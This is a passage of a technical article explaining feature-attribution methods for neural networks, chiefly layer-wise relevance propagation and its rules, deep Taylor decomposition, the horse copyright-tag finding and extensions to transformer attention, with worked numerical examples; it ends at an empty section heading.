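# Layer-wise relevance propagation and model-agnostic explainers: how they explain neural network outputs, and their limits

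## Explaining an output by scoring its inputs

Feature attribution explains a neural network's output for one input by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The list of scores is called an attribution. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the entries on a loan application or the words of a question. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes these scores by tracing the output backward through the network's layers. LIME and SHAP compute them by altering the input and recording how the output changes. All three methods give post-hoc explanations, meaning they explain a trained model that was not designed to be interpretable.

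These scores have practical uses. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed them for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and found that the scores were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. Using the same method, they found that a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for wrongly counted the name "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question. Both findings are useful only if the scores describe the network correctly, which is hard to establish, partly because "contributed" has no single meaning.

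### What a network computes

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, which would be easy to explain because each input would contribute its weight times its value.

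The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each class. The units' raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. An attribution explains a single number, the target score, which the user has to choose. Choosing between a logit and a probability matters because a patch of an image can raise the probability of "cat" by lowering the logit for "dog", without changing the logit for "cat".

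A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases is small enough to work through by hand, and later sections return to it:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

y = 2·h1 − h2

At the input x = (2, 1), both hidden units have activation 3, so y = 6 − 3 = 3. We take y as the target score and ask how much of that 3 comes from x1 and how much from x2.

### One output, several attributions

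The most direct approach is to remove an input and see what happens. The leave-one-out score of input i is

f(x) − f(x with xi set to 0),

where f is the target score as a function of the input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call this method Occlusion-1. For the small network it takes only a few evaluations.

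| Input | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the actual input | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1), without x1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0), without x2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 0), without either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing x1 lowers y from 3 to 2, and removing x2 lowers it from 3 to 0. The leave-one-out scores are therefore (1, 3).

Another approach uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input moves slightly. Gradient times input gives input i the score

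xi · ∂f/∂xi.

Gradient times input is based on the linear case, where the product is exactly each input's contribution. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes the method as roughly treating the network as a linear model. At (2, 1) both hidden units are active, so the ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and y = 2(x1 + x2) − (2·x1 − x2) = 3·x2. The gradient is (0, 3), and multiplying it by the input gives scores of (0, 3).

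Leave-one-out gives x1 a score of 1 and the gradient gives it 0, and both calculations are correct. If x2 stays at 1 and x1 falls from 2, y does not change at first, because the falls in h1 and h2 cancel out. At x1 = 0.5, h2 switches off and no longer offsets the fall in h1, so y drops from 3 to 2 as x1 goes to 0. The gradient describes only the flat stretch around the actual input, while the leave-one-out score covers the whole change in x1 from 2 to 0. Ancona and colleagues show that the leave-one-out score equals the input times the average gradient over that change, which here is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

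The leave-one-out scores add up to 4, although y is only 3. The table shows that x1 alone produces nothing, x2 alone produces 2, and together they produce 3. The last unit of output needs both inputs, so leave-one-out counts it twice, once in each input's score.

Gradient times input can fail more badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the output depends only on x. They designed integrated gradients to fix this. The method starts from a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Each input's score is its average gradient times its difference from its baseline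 value, and the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the actual input and at the baseline.

With a baseline of 0, the single input of that network now gets a score of 1, as it should. In the two-input network, integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives (0, 3), the same as gradient times input, because both hidden units stay active along the whole line. With a baseline of (0, 1), the scores become (1, 0), because only x1 differs from the baseline and the output's entire rise from 2 to 3 is attributed to it.

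Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar two-input example and conclude that the attributions disagree without error, because each is valid for the comparison it makes. They also argue more broadly that no attribution method is free of assumptions. This seems right, and the assumptions are easy to miss. Gradient times input, for example, has an implicit baseline of zero, since an input at zero always scores zero. In a photograph, zero may mean a black pixel. In climate data rescaled around the average, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out, zero means average conditions, so the scores explain a departure from the average prediction. Some attributions are still better than others, because a method can give the wrong answer for a given comparison.

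The gradient on its own, without the multiplication, measures how the output would react to a change in each input, rather than how much each input contributed to it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is almost ten times larger for x2, so the next dollar should go there. But if the investor started with $100,000 in x1 and $1,000 in x2, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from x1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows the same difference in a photograph of a scooter. Scores from the gradient alone highlighted empty street, because motorbike-like shapes drawn there would have raised the score for "scooter". They are therefore a poor account of what the classifier responded to in this photograph.

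Ancona and colleagues proved that these differences disappear when a model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. They compared five methods, including leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients and a version of LRP. The scores of a group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group, for groups of every size, only in this linear case, and all five methods then agree. A shallow network that judged film reviews came close to this, because each word's contribution depended little on context. In other models, some effects depend on several inputs together. A single score per input can't show these effects separately, so each method has to include them in the individual scores in some way. The researchers tested this on an image of a handwritten digit by blanking out pixels in order of their scores. The output fell faster at first with the leave-one-out ranking, but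 after about twenty pixels it fell further with the integrated gradients ranking, because leave-one-out had missed some pixels that mattered in combination.

### From two numbers to a page of text

In a language model the inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. An attribution method scores each of these numbers and usually adds up the scores to get one score per token. Most current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. One kind, the feed-forward layer, processes each token's vector separately. It computes weighted sums, applies a ReLU or a similar function, and computes weighted sums again. It has the same form as the small network above but is larger. In the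 original transformer, each feed-forward layer takes in 512 numbers, has 2,048 hidden units and outputs 512 numbers.

Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. It takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token that the token can attend to, divides each result by the square root of the key's dimension d, and applies softmax to get positive weights that add up to 1. The output for the token is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of "bank", whose meaning depends on whether a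 word such as "river" appears nearby. Attention adds information from "river" to the vector for "bank".

Attention complicates attribution in two ways. First, a feed-forward layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but an attention layer computes its weights from each text and multiplies them by values that also come from the text. Inputs interact through these products, and one score per input describes such interactions worst. Second, softmax can have an extremely small gradient, which, as in the one-input network, need not mean a small contribution. Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot products by √d because they suspected that large ones shrink the gradient in this way.

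The model writes text one token at a time. From the prompt it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

p(response | prompt) = p(y1 | prompt) · p(y2 | prompt, y1) · p(y3 | prompt, y1, y2) · …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response can serve as a single target score. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) lists logits, probabilities, losses and log-likelihoods as quantities an attribution might explain. Nguyen also points out a difficulty that classifiers do not have, which is that every token the model writes is an output at one step and an input at the next.

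### Faithful or merely convincing

Once a method has returned its list for a fixed target score and baseline, the explanation can be judged by two standards that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning that the model never used, whereas an implausible explanation would at least have made the judge cautious.

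Helping people make better decisions does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is random. People also cannot check faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. The retinal scores are plausible because they landed on apparent lesions, but this does not show that they are faithful, since a doctor would expect lesions to matter whether or not the network relied on them.

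Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. They can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that the results can vary across tasks and models. Sun also treats utility, whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. This standard is more useful than an all-or-nothing one, but anyone who relies on an explanation must show that it is faithful enough for their purpose.

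Researchers disagree about how to explain a neural network's output, and about whether any explanation made afterward can be trusted. LRP traces the computation backward because its developers hold that the network's own weights and activations show how it arrived at its output. LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered inputs. They are model-agnostic, meaning they need only inputs and outputs, so they work even when the network's internals are inaccessible. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distrust any explanation made after the fact and would rather build models that people can understand from the start.

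## Layer-wise relevance propagation: tracing the output back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed into it, and continues until the shares reach the input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the relevance of the pixels forms a heatmap of the image.

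The main argument for working this way is that the network has already computed most of what an explanation needs. To produce an output, it computes exactly how much each neuron adds to or subtracts from each sum in the next layer. LRP uses these amounts, so it does not depend on how the network handles altered inputs. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, sets three requirements for attribution scores: they should add up to the output, at least approximately; a feature should score only if it is present in the input and the model uses it; and a positive score should mean evidence for the prediction, a negative one evidence against it. In a linear model, multiplying each feature's value by its weight gives scores that meet all three requirements. A deep network is not linear, but each of its neurons computes a weighted sum,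 so LRP applies the same method one neuron at a time.

LRP is also fast. The image classifier VGG-16 takes about 15.5 billion operations to process one image. LRP adds roughly one backward pass, whereas a method that alters the input has to repeat the whole computation for every altered copy. However, LRP requires access to the weights and activations, and someone has to design a suitable rule for each kind of layer.

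### Conservation and messages

The central requirement is conservation, which means that the total relevance is the same at every layer:

f(x) = … = Σk Rk = Σi Ri = … = Σd Rd

Here k runs over the neurons of one layer, i over those of the layer below, and d over the inputs. Bach and colleagues enforce conservation through messages. The message Ri←k is the relevance that neuron k passes down to neuron i, and the messages have to meet two conditions:

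Rk = Σi Ri←k (a neuron passes down exactly the relevance it has)

Ri = Σk Ri←k (a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives)

If both hold everywhere, no relevance can appear or disappear on the way down.

Conservation says little about which input should get what, and Bach and colleagues are open about this. They define LRP as a set of constraints, not as an algorithm, and they warn that a solution need be neither unique nor meaningful. Their counterexample is a model with a single layer, in which each of V inputs contributes one term cd and there is a bias b:

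f(x) = b + c1 + c2 + … + cV

One way to conserve relevance is to divide the output in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring its sign:

Rd = f(x) · |cd| / Σj |cj|

Suppose that a loan model has no bias, that an applicant's income adds 5 to the score and that their debts subtract 2, so the output is 3. This formula gives income 2.14 and debts 0.86. The scores add up to 3, but they present the debts as a point in the applicant's favor. The alternative that Bach and colleagues prefer is

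Rd = b/V + cd,

which gives 5 and −2. These also add up to 3, and the signs are right. So conservation can rule out some bad explanations, but an explanation that satisfies it may still be absurd.

### The basic rule

What makes the difference is how a neuron divides its relevance. Write ai for the activation of neuron i and wik for the weight from i to k. Neuron i then contributes zik = ai · wik to neuron k, and the total input to k is zk = Σi zik + bk, where bk is the bias. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues makes each message proportional to the contribution:

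Ri←k = (zik / zk) · Rk

In the two-input network from the previous section, the input (2, 1) produced an activation of 3 in each hidden unit and an output of y = 2·3 − 3 = 3. The first hidden unit contributed 6 to the output and the second −3, so their relevances are 6 and −3. The first unit received 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so it passes two thirds of its relevance to x1 and one third to x2. The second unit received 4 from x1 and −1 from x2, so it passes 4/3 of its relevance to x1 and −1/3 to x2.

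| Neuron | Relevance | Message to x1 | Message to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| h2 | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The second hidden unit lowers the output, so its relevance is negative. The input x2 reduces that unit's activation, so the message from the unit to x2 is positive. For x1, the positive contribution through one unit and the negative contribution through the other cancel exactly.

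The result, (0, 3), is also what gradient times input gave. This is no coincidence. In a ReLU network without biases, the two methods always agree, and the proof goes layer by layer. At the output, relevance equals the output times 1, which is its gradient with respect to itself. Now suppose that every neuron k in some layer has relevance ak · gk, where gk is the gradient of the output with respect to ak. If k is active, the ReLU leaves its sum unchanged and ak = zk. The zk in the basic rule then cancels, and the message to neuron i is ai · wik · gk. If k is inactive, its activation and relevance are zero and it passes nothing down, just as no gradient flows through it. Adding up the messages gives

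Ri = ai · Σk wik · gk (over the active neurons k),

and by the chain rule this sum is the gradient with respect to ai. The argument then repeats until it reaches the inputs. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit Shrikumar and colleagues with first noticing the equivalence, in 2016.

With biases, the basic rule still matches gradient times input as long as zk includes them, but it no longer conserves relevance. Bach and colleagues show that the messages from neuron k then add up to Rk · (1 − bk/zk), so the bias absorbs part of the relevance or adds to it. The one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an extreme case. At x = 2, its hidden unit is off and the output bias of 1 accounts for the whole output, so x gets a score of zero under both the basic rule and gradient times input.

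If LRP had only the basic rule, the equivalence would weaken much of the case for it, because LRP would be an elaborate way to compute what the gradient already gives, with the same faults. The distinctive claims made for LRP therefore depend on its other rules.

### Rules for contributions that cancel

These rules address a weakness of the basic rule when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives 10.1 from one input and −10 from another, so its sum is 0.1, and its relevance is also 0.1. The basic rule passes down relevances of 10.1 and −10, each about a hundred times the neuron's own relevance in magnitude. Across a deep network, many such pairs produce a noisy heatmap of strong positive and negative scores.

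The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

Ri←k = zik / (zk + ε · sign(zk)) · Rk

The constant ε keeps messages bounded when zk is close to zero, and it reduces relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. With ε = 1, the messages in the example shrink to about 0.92 and −0.91. But the constant absorbs relevance, so conservation no longer holds exactly, and a very large ε absorbs nearly everything. The values used in practice vary widely. Arras, Osman and Samek used 0.001 in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020).

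The gamma rule increases the positive weights before it computes the shares. With w⁺ = max(0, w), it is

Ri←k = ai · (wik + γ·wik⁺) / Σj aj · (wjk + γ·wjk⁺) · Rk

This favors evidence for a neuron's activation over evidence against it. With γ = 1, the messages in the example become about 0.20 and −0.10. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives robustness as the reason for setting γ above zero. It also notes that the simple formula assumes positive activations, and it describes a generalized version for networks whose activations can be negative.

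The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Writing z⁺ and z⁻ for the positive and negative parts of a contribution, it is

Ri←k = (α · zik⁺ / Σj zjk⁺ − β · zik⁻ / Σj zjk⁻) · Rk, with α − β = 1

The user sets how much the negative evidence counts. Bach and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, which reverses the sign of β. A neuron whose contributions are all positive needs an exception, because the second denominator, the sum of its negative contributions, is zero. Dropping that term would multiply the neuron's relevance by α.

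Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which uses only positive contributions:

Ri←k = zik⁺ / Σj zjk⁺ · Rk

In the example, the first input gets the entire 0.1 and the second gets nothing. As γ grows without limit, the gamma rule approaches the z-plus rule.

On the two-input network the rules give very different answers.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
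| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.52 | 1.48 | 3 |
| z-plus | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The gamma rule gives the hidden units relevances of 4 and −1 instead of 6 and −3, so the second unit's negative contribution counts for less. The z-plus rule gives them 3 and 0, so all the relevance passes through the first unit, to which x1 contributed twice as much as x2. The basic rule ranks x2 far above x1, while z-plus ranks x1 first. Conservation can't show which ranking is right, because the basic, gamma and z-plus scores each add up to exactly 3.

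Z-plus can be defended as answering the narrower question of which inputs supported the neurons that supported the output, but the answer can mislead. Sarpong and Commey point out that under some LRP rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. For example, let y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1), with nonnegative inputs such as pixel intensities. Then y always equals x2, so x1 has no effect. At (x1, x2) = (2, 1), z-plus leaves out the second ReLU because it lowers the output, and gives x1 a score of 2/3 and x2 only 1/3.

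### Choosing rules for a real network

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. A unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the layer below and shares its weights with units at other positions, but it still computes a weighted sum, so the rules above apply unchanged. Some other layers need their own rules. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest activation in each small group, so one common rule sends all the relevance to the neuron with that activation. The input layer may also need a special rule, because a black pixel has the value zero and would get no relevance under any of the rules above, even if the black areas matter. The w² rule avoids this by dividing relevance according to the squared weights alone.

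Practitioners usually mix rules. Sixt and Landgraf describe one common combination, from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, that uses z-plus in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output. Sarpong and Commey report that such mixtures were more faithful in experiments than any single rule. This is the best answer to the criticism that LRP is just a renamed gradient method, because a mixture is no longer equivalent to gradient times input and can be better.

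It is hard to know which mixture to use. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the main issue with the modified rules as the need to adjust parameters or mix rules for each dataset, and *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to choose the parameters. Montavon, Binder and colleagues' overview of the method, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), advises users to study the network's layers closely and to find out which kind of explanation people understand most easily. Studying the layers is sound advice, but looking for the explanation people understand most easily encourages users to pick the most plausible heatmap, which need not be the most faithful one.

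### Deep Taylor decomposition

A theory that picked out the right rule would remove much of this difficulty. Grégoire Montavon and colleagues proposed one in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). It starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point x̃ plus its slope there times the distance from it:

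f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σi (xi − x̃i) · ∂f/∂xi(x̃)

If x̃ is a root point, meaning f(x̃) = 0, the output splits into one term per input, and these terms can serve as scores. For a photograph, a good root point is the same image with only the detected object removed.

For a whole deep network this tends to fail. A tiny change to the pixels can bring the output down to zero, and the resulting root point looks just like the original photograph. The gradients of deep networks are also noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. A single neuron is a simple function, and finding a root point only means moving its inputs in some direction v until its sum reaches zero. Each direction produces a propagation rule:

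Ri←k = (wik · vi / Σj wjk · vj) · Rk

The second hidden unit of the small network, h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2), shows how the rules arise. At the input (2, 1), its activation is 3.

| How the inputs move | Root point | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shrink in proportion | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | Basic |
| Only x1, whose weight is positive, shrinks | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 | z-plus |
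| Both move along the weights (2, −1) | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 | w² |

In this theory the rules are not arbitrary, because each one compares the neuron's actual input with a different input at which the neuron would output zero. However, *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that the theory covers the alpha-beta rule only when α = 1 and β = 0, which is the z-plus rule.

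Sixt and Landgraf examined whether the justification holds beyond a single layer, to understand an earlier finding that z-plus heatmaps can stay the same when the last layer's weights are randomized. Their first objection is that the usual rules do not ensure that root points lie where the first-order expansion is valid. A ReLU network is exactly linear within a region of inputs where its gradient is constant, and the expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge these regions.

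To test this, Sixt and Landgraf built a network with three layers of ten neurons, gave it random weights and computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs. They then checked whether the gradient at each root point matched the gradient at the input, as it must if both points lie in the same linear region. Every rule they tried produced some root points that failed this check. Some root points also gave the same network output as the original input, so they could not explain that output. The experiment shows that the theory does not guarantee valid root points, but because the network was small and untrained, it does not show how often the problem occurs in practice. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

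Their second, more damaging objection is that deep Taylor decomposition can justify any explanation, given suitable root points. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point, which is gradient times input when that point is zero. If the root points move with the input, the scores also depend on how they move, which the theory hardly restricts. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, the scores from game theory that underlie SHAP. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a certain set of axioms, and deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result.

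Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page from the Berlin institute where several of LRP's developers have worked, gives Taylor decomposition as the method's theoretical justification and does not address these objections. The original paper supports a better defense, because Bach and colleagues defined LRP without Taylor expansions and described applying them layer by layer as one way to approximate it. LRP can therefore still be used if the Taylor justification fails, but its heatmaps would have no mathematical guarantee. Samek, Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted mathematical definition of an explanation, so LRP has to be judged by what its heatmaps reveal.

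### The horse classifier

LRP's best-known finding concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used to compare image classifiers. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) applied LRP to two models trained to recognize its 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes descriptions of small patches of a photograph in one long list of statistics, which it feeds to a linear classifier. The two models were almost equally good at recognizing horses. Their average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks photographs with the object above those without it, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

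Because the second model was not a neural network, the researchers had to extend LRP to it. They divided its output among the statistics, then among the patches, and then spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. For the division among patches, they chose the epsilon rule with ε = 100, even though it violated conservation, because it gave the best heatmaps in a test that disturbed the most relevant parts of the image first and recorded how fast the output fell.

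In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly in the bottom left corner of the photograph, where a small copyright tag named the source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Samek and Müller write in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that neither the competition's organizers nor its participants had noticed this for many years.

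Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed up the finding in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Sebastian Lapuschkin had published the earlier papers under the name Bach.) When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labeled the car a horse.

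The title refers to Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which cites the tag as a modern counterpart, recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been reading the questioner's posture. An experiment settled both cases. The heatmap showed the researchers where to look, and editing the photographs proved that the tag mattered. This is strong evidence that LRP can lead people to a real fault that accuracy figures hide, but weaker evidence that its scores are accurate in general. Covering up one part of the photograph at a time would probably have exposed the tag too.

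In the same comparison, the Fisher vector classifier used a less artificial shortcut for boats, with relevance mainly on the water in the lower part of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", while the network's heatmap still showed positive evidence along the wreck's outline.

The model that relied on the tag was not a neural network, so the horse example provides little evidence of how well LRP explains one. The 2019 study includes a better example. Going through heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks the heatmaps for a whole class to a common size and groups similar ones automatically. It sorted the heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs into four groups. One centered on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and two on the tag, with upright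 photographs in one and wide photographs in the other.

It revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for an aeroplane. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

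They also used LRP on neural networks that play Atari video games. In the pinball game, the heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. Recordings of play confirmed that the network never used them and instead nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a scoring switch. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, they computed heatmaps throughout training. Relevance rose at the edge of the wall as the networks learned to dig a tunnel there and send the ball behind the bricks. Maps of the gradient's size for the same networks showed no response to the tunnel.

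## Relevance propagation in transformers and language models

Every LRP rule described so far divides up a sum whose weights stay fixed after training. Transformers also perform three operations that do not work this way. Softmax turns attention's matching scores into weights, attention multiplies those weights by values that also depend on the text, and normalization layers rescale each token's vector to a standard size. When researchers applied the older rules to these operations, relevance doubled, vanished or grew far too large.

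### Where the older rules fail

Multiplication is the simplest case. Suppose an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5 to give 4. The epsilon rule is designed for a fixed weight and an input, but here both factors depend on the text. Treating each factor in turn as the input gives each the full relevance of 4, for a total of 8. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that the same doubling happens in the matrix product of a whole attention layer.

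Normalization makes relevance vanish. The version in the Llama models divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (3, 4) this is about 3.54, so the output is (0.85, 1.13). If we explain the 0.85 by gradient times input, the first entry gets 0.54 and the second −0.54, which add up to zero. The cancellation is unavoidable, because doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged, and the sum of the scores measures how the output responds to exactly that kind of rescaling. Real layers add a tiny constant ε to the denominator, so a little relevance survives. For LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived how much:

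Σi R(xi) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) · Σi R(yi)

With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.000001, about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

Softmax causes the opposite problem, because even when all N of its inputs are zero, each output is 1/N and can have relevance to pass back. Some earlier versions of LRP passed each output's relevance directly to the matching input, and others spread the part that the inputs could not account for evenly among them. Both methods can assign relevance to an input of zero, and the next rule applied then divides by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both on LLaMA 2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter language model, the relevance scores reached magnitudes of 10¹⁵ and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

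### Constant weights or shared credit

Ali and colleagues avoid all three problems by treating the troublesome quantities as constants. Their method is usually called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Once the model has computed its attention weights for a text, CP-LRP treats them as if training had fixed them, and the basic rule applies:

R(xi) = Σj (xi · pij / Σi′ xi′ · pi′j) · R(yj)

Here pij is the weight that output position j gives to token i. CP-LRP also treats the divisor in a normalization layer as a constant. In the example above, the first entry of the vector then gets the whole 0.85 and the second gets nothing.

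The drawback is that CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the queries and keys, whose match determined the attention weights. It can trace what information attention moved, but not why attention selected it. If a model uses "river" to interpret "bank", CP-LRP assigns relevance to "river" for the information it contributes, but assigns none to either word for the match between them.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends relevance down both paths. It splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so each factor gets half. The argument for equal shares is that the product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither can claim more of it than the other, and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same split. For attention weights A, values V and outputs O, the rule becomes

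R(Aji) = Σp Aji · Vip · R(Ojp) / (2·Ojp + ε)

For softmax, AttnLRP replaces the function with its linear approximation at the actual input. With inputs xi and outputs si, this gives

R(xi) = xi · (R(si) − si · Σj R(sj))

An input of zero now gets a relevance of zero, which prevents the explosion. AttnLRP treats the remainder from the linear approximation as a bias, which absorbs some of the relevance.

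A small attention layer shows how the methods differ. Suppose a token attends to two others, which have matching scores of 2 and 0 and values of 5 and 1. Softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 4.52.

| Method | Value 5 | Value 1 | Score 2 | Score 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4.40 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0 | 5.36 |
| CP-LRP | 4.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 4.52 |
| AttnLRP | 2.20 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0 | 2.68 |

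Gradient times input assigns relevance that adds up to more than the output being explained, and the excess grows one step further back, at the matching score. This score is the product of a query and a key. Gradient times input gives the score's full relevance of 0.84 to each of them, while AttnLRP gives each half, or 0.42. CP-LRP conserves relevance exactly, but in AttnLRP the softmax bias absorbs about 40% of the output.

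Achtibat and colleagues regard the absorbed relevance as preserved because it belongs to the bias, but it never reaches a token. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces differences between logits to study language models' mistakes on realistic benchmarks. It acknowledges that AttnLRP relaxes conservation, but uses the method because it is more faithful than the alternatives. Prioritizing faithfulness over conservation seems reasonable, since scores can add up perfectly and still be wrong.

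The theory behind AttnLRP supports it less than its derivations suggest, so the case for the method has to come from experiments. The derivations rely on deep Taylor decomposition, in which the choice of reference point determines the explanation. AttnLRP expands softmax around the actual input but expands normalization around zero, because expanding normalization around the actual input would lose almost all the relevance. Both choices are sensible, but Sixt and Landgraf objected that this kind of freedom lets the theory justify any explanation. AttnLRP's scores also depend on how the network's computation is written, and they match leave-one-out scores poorly.

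### One backward pass

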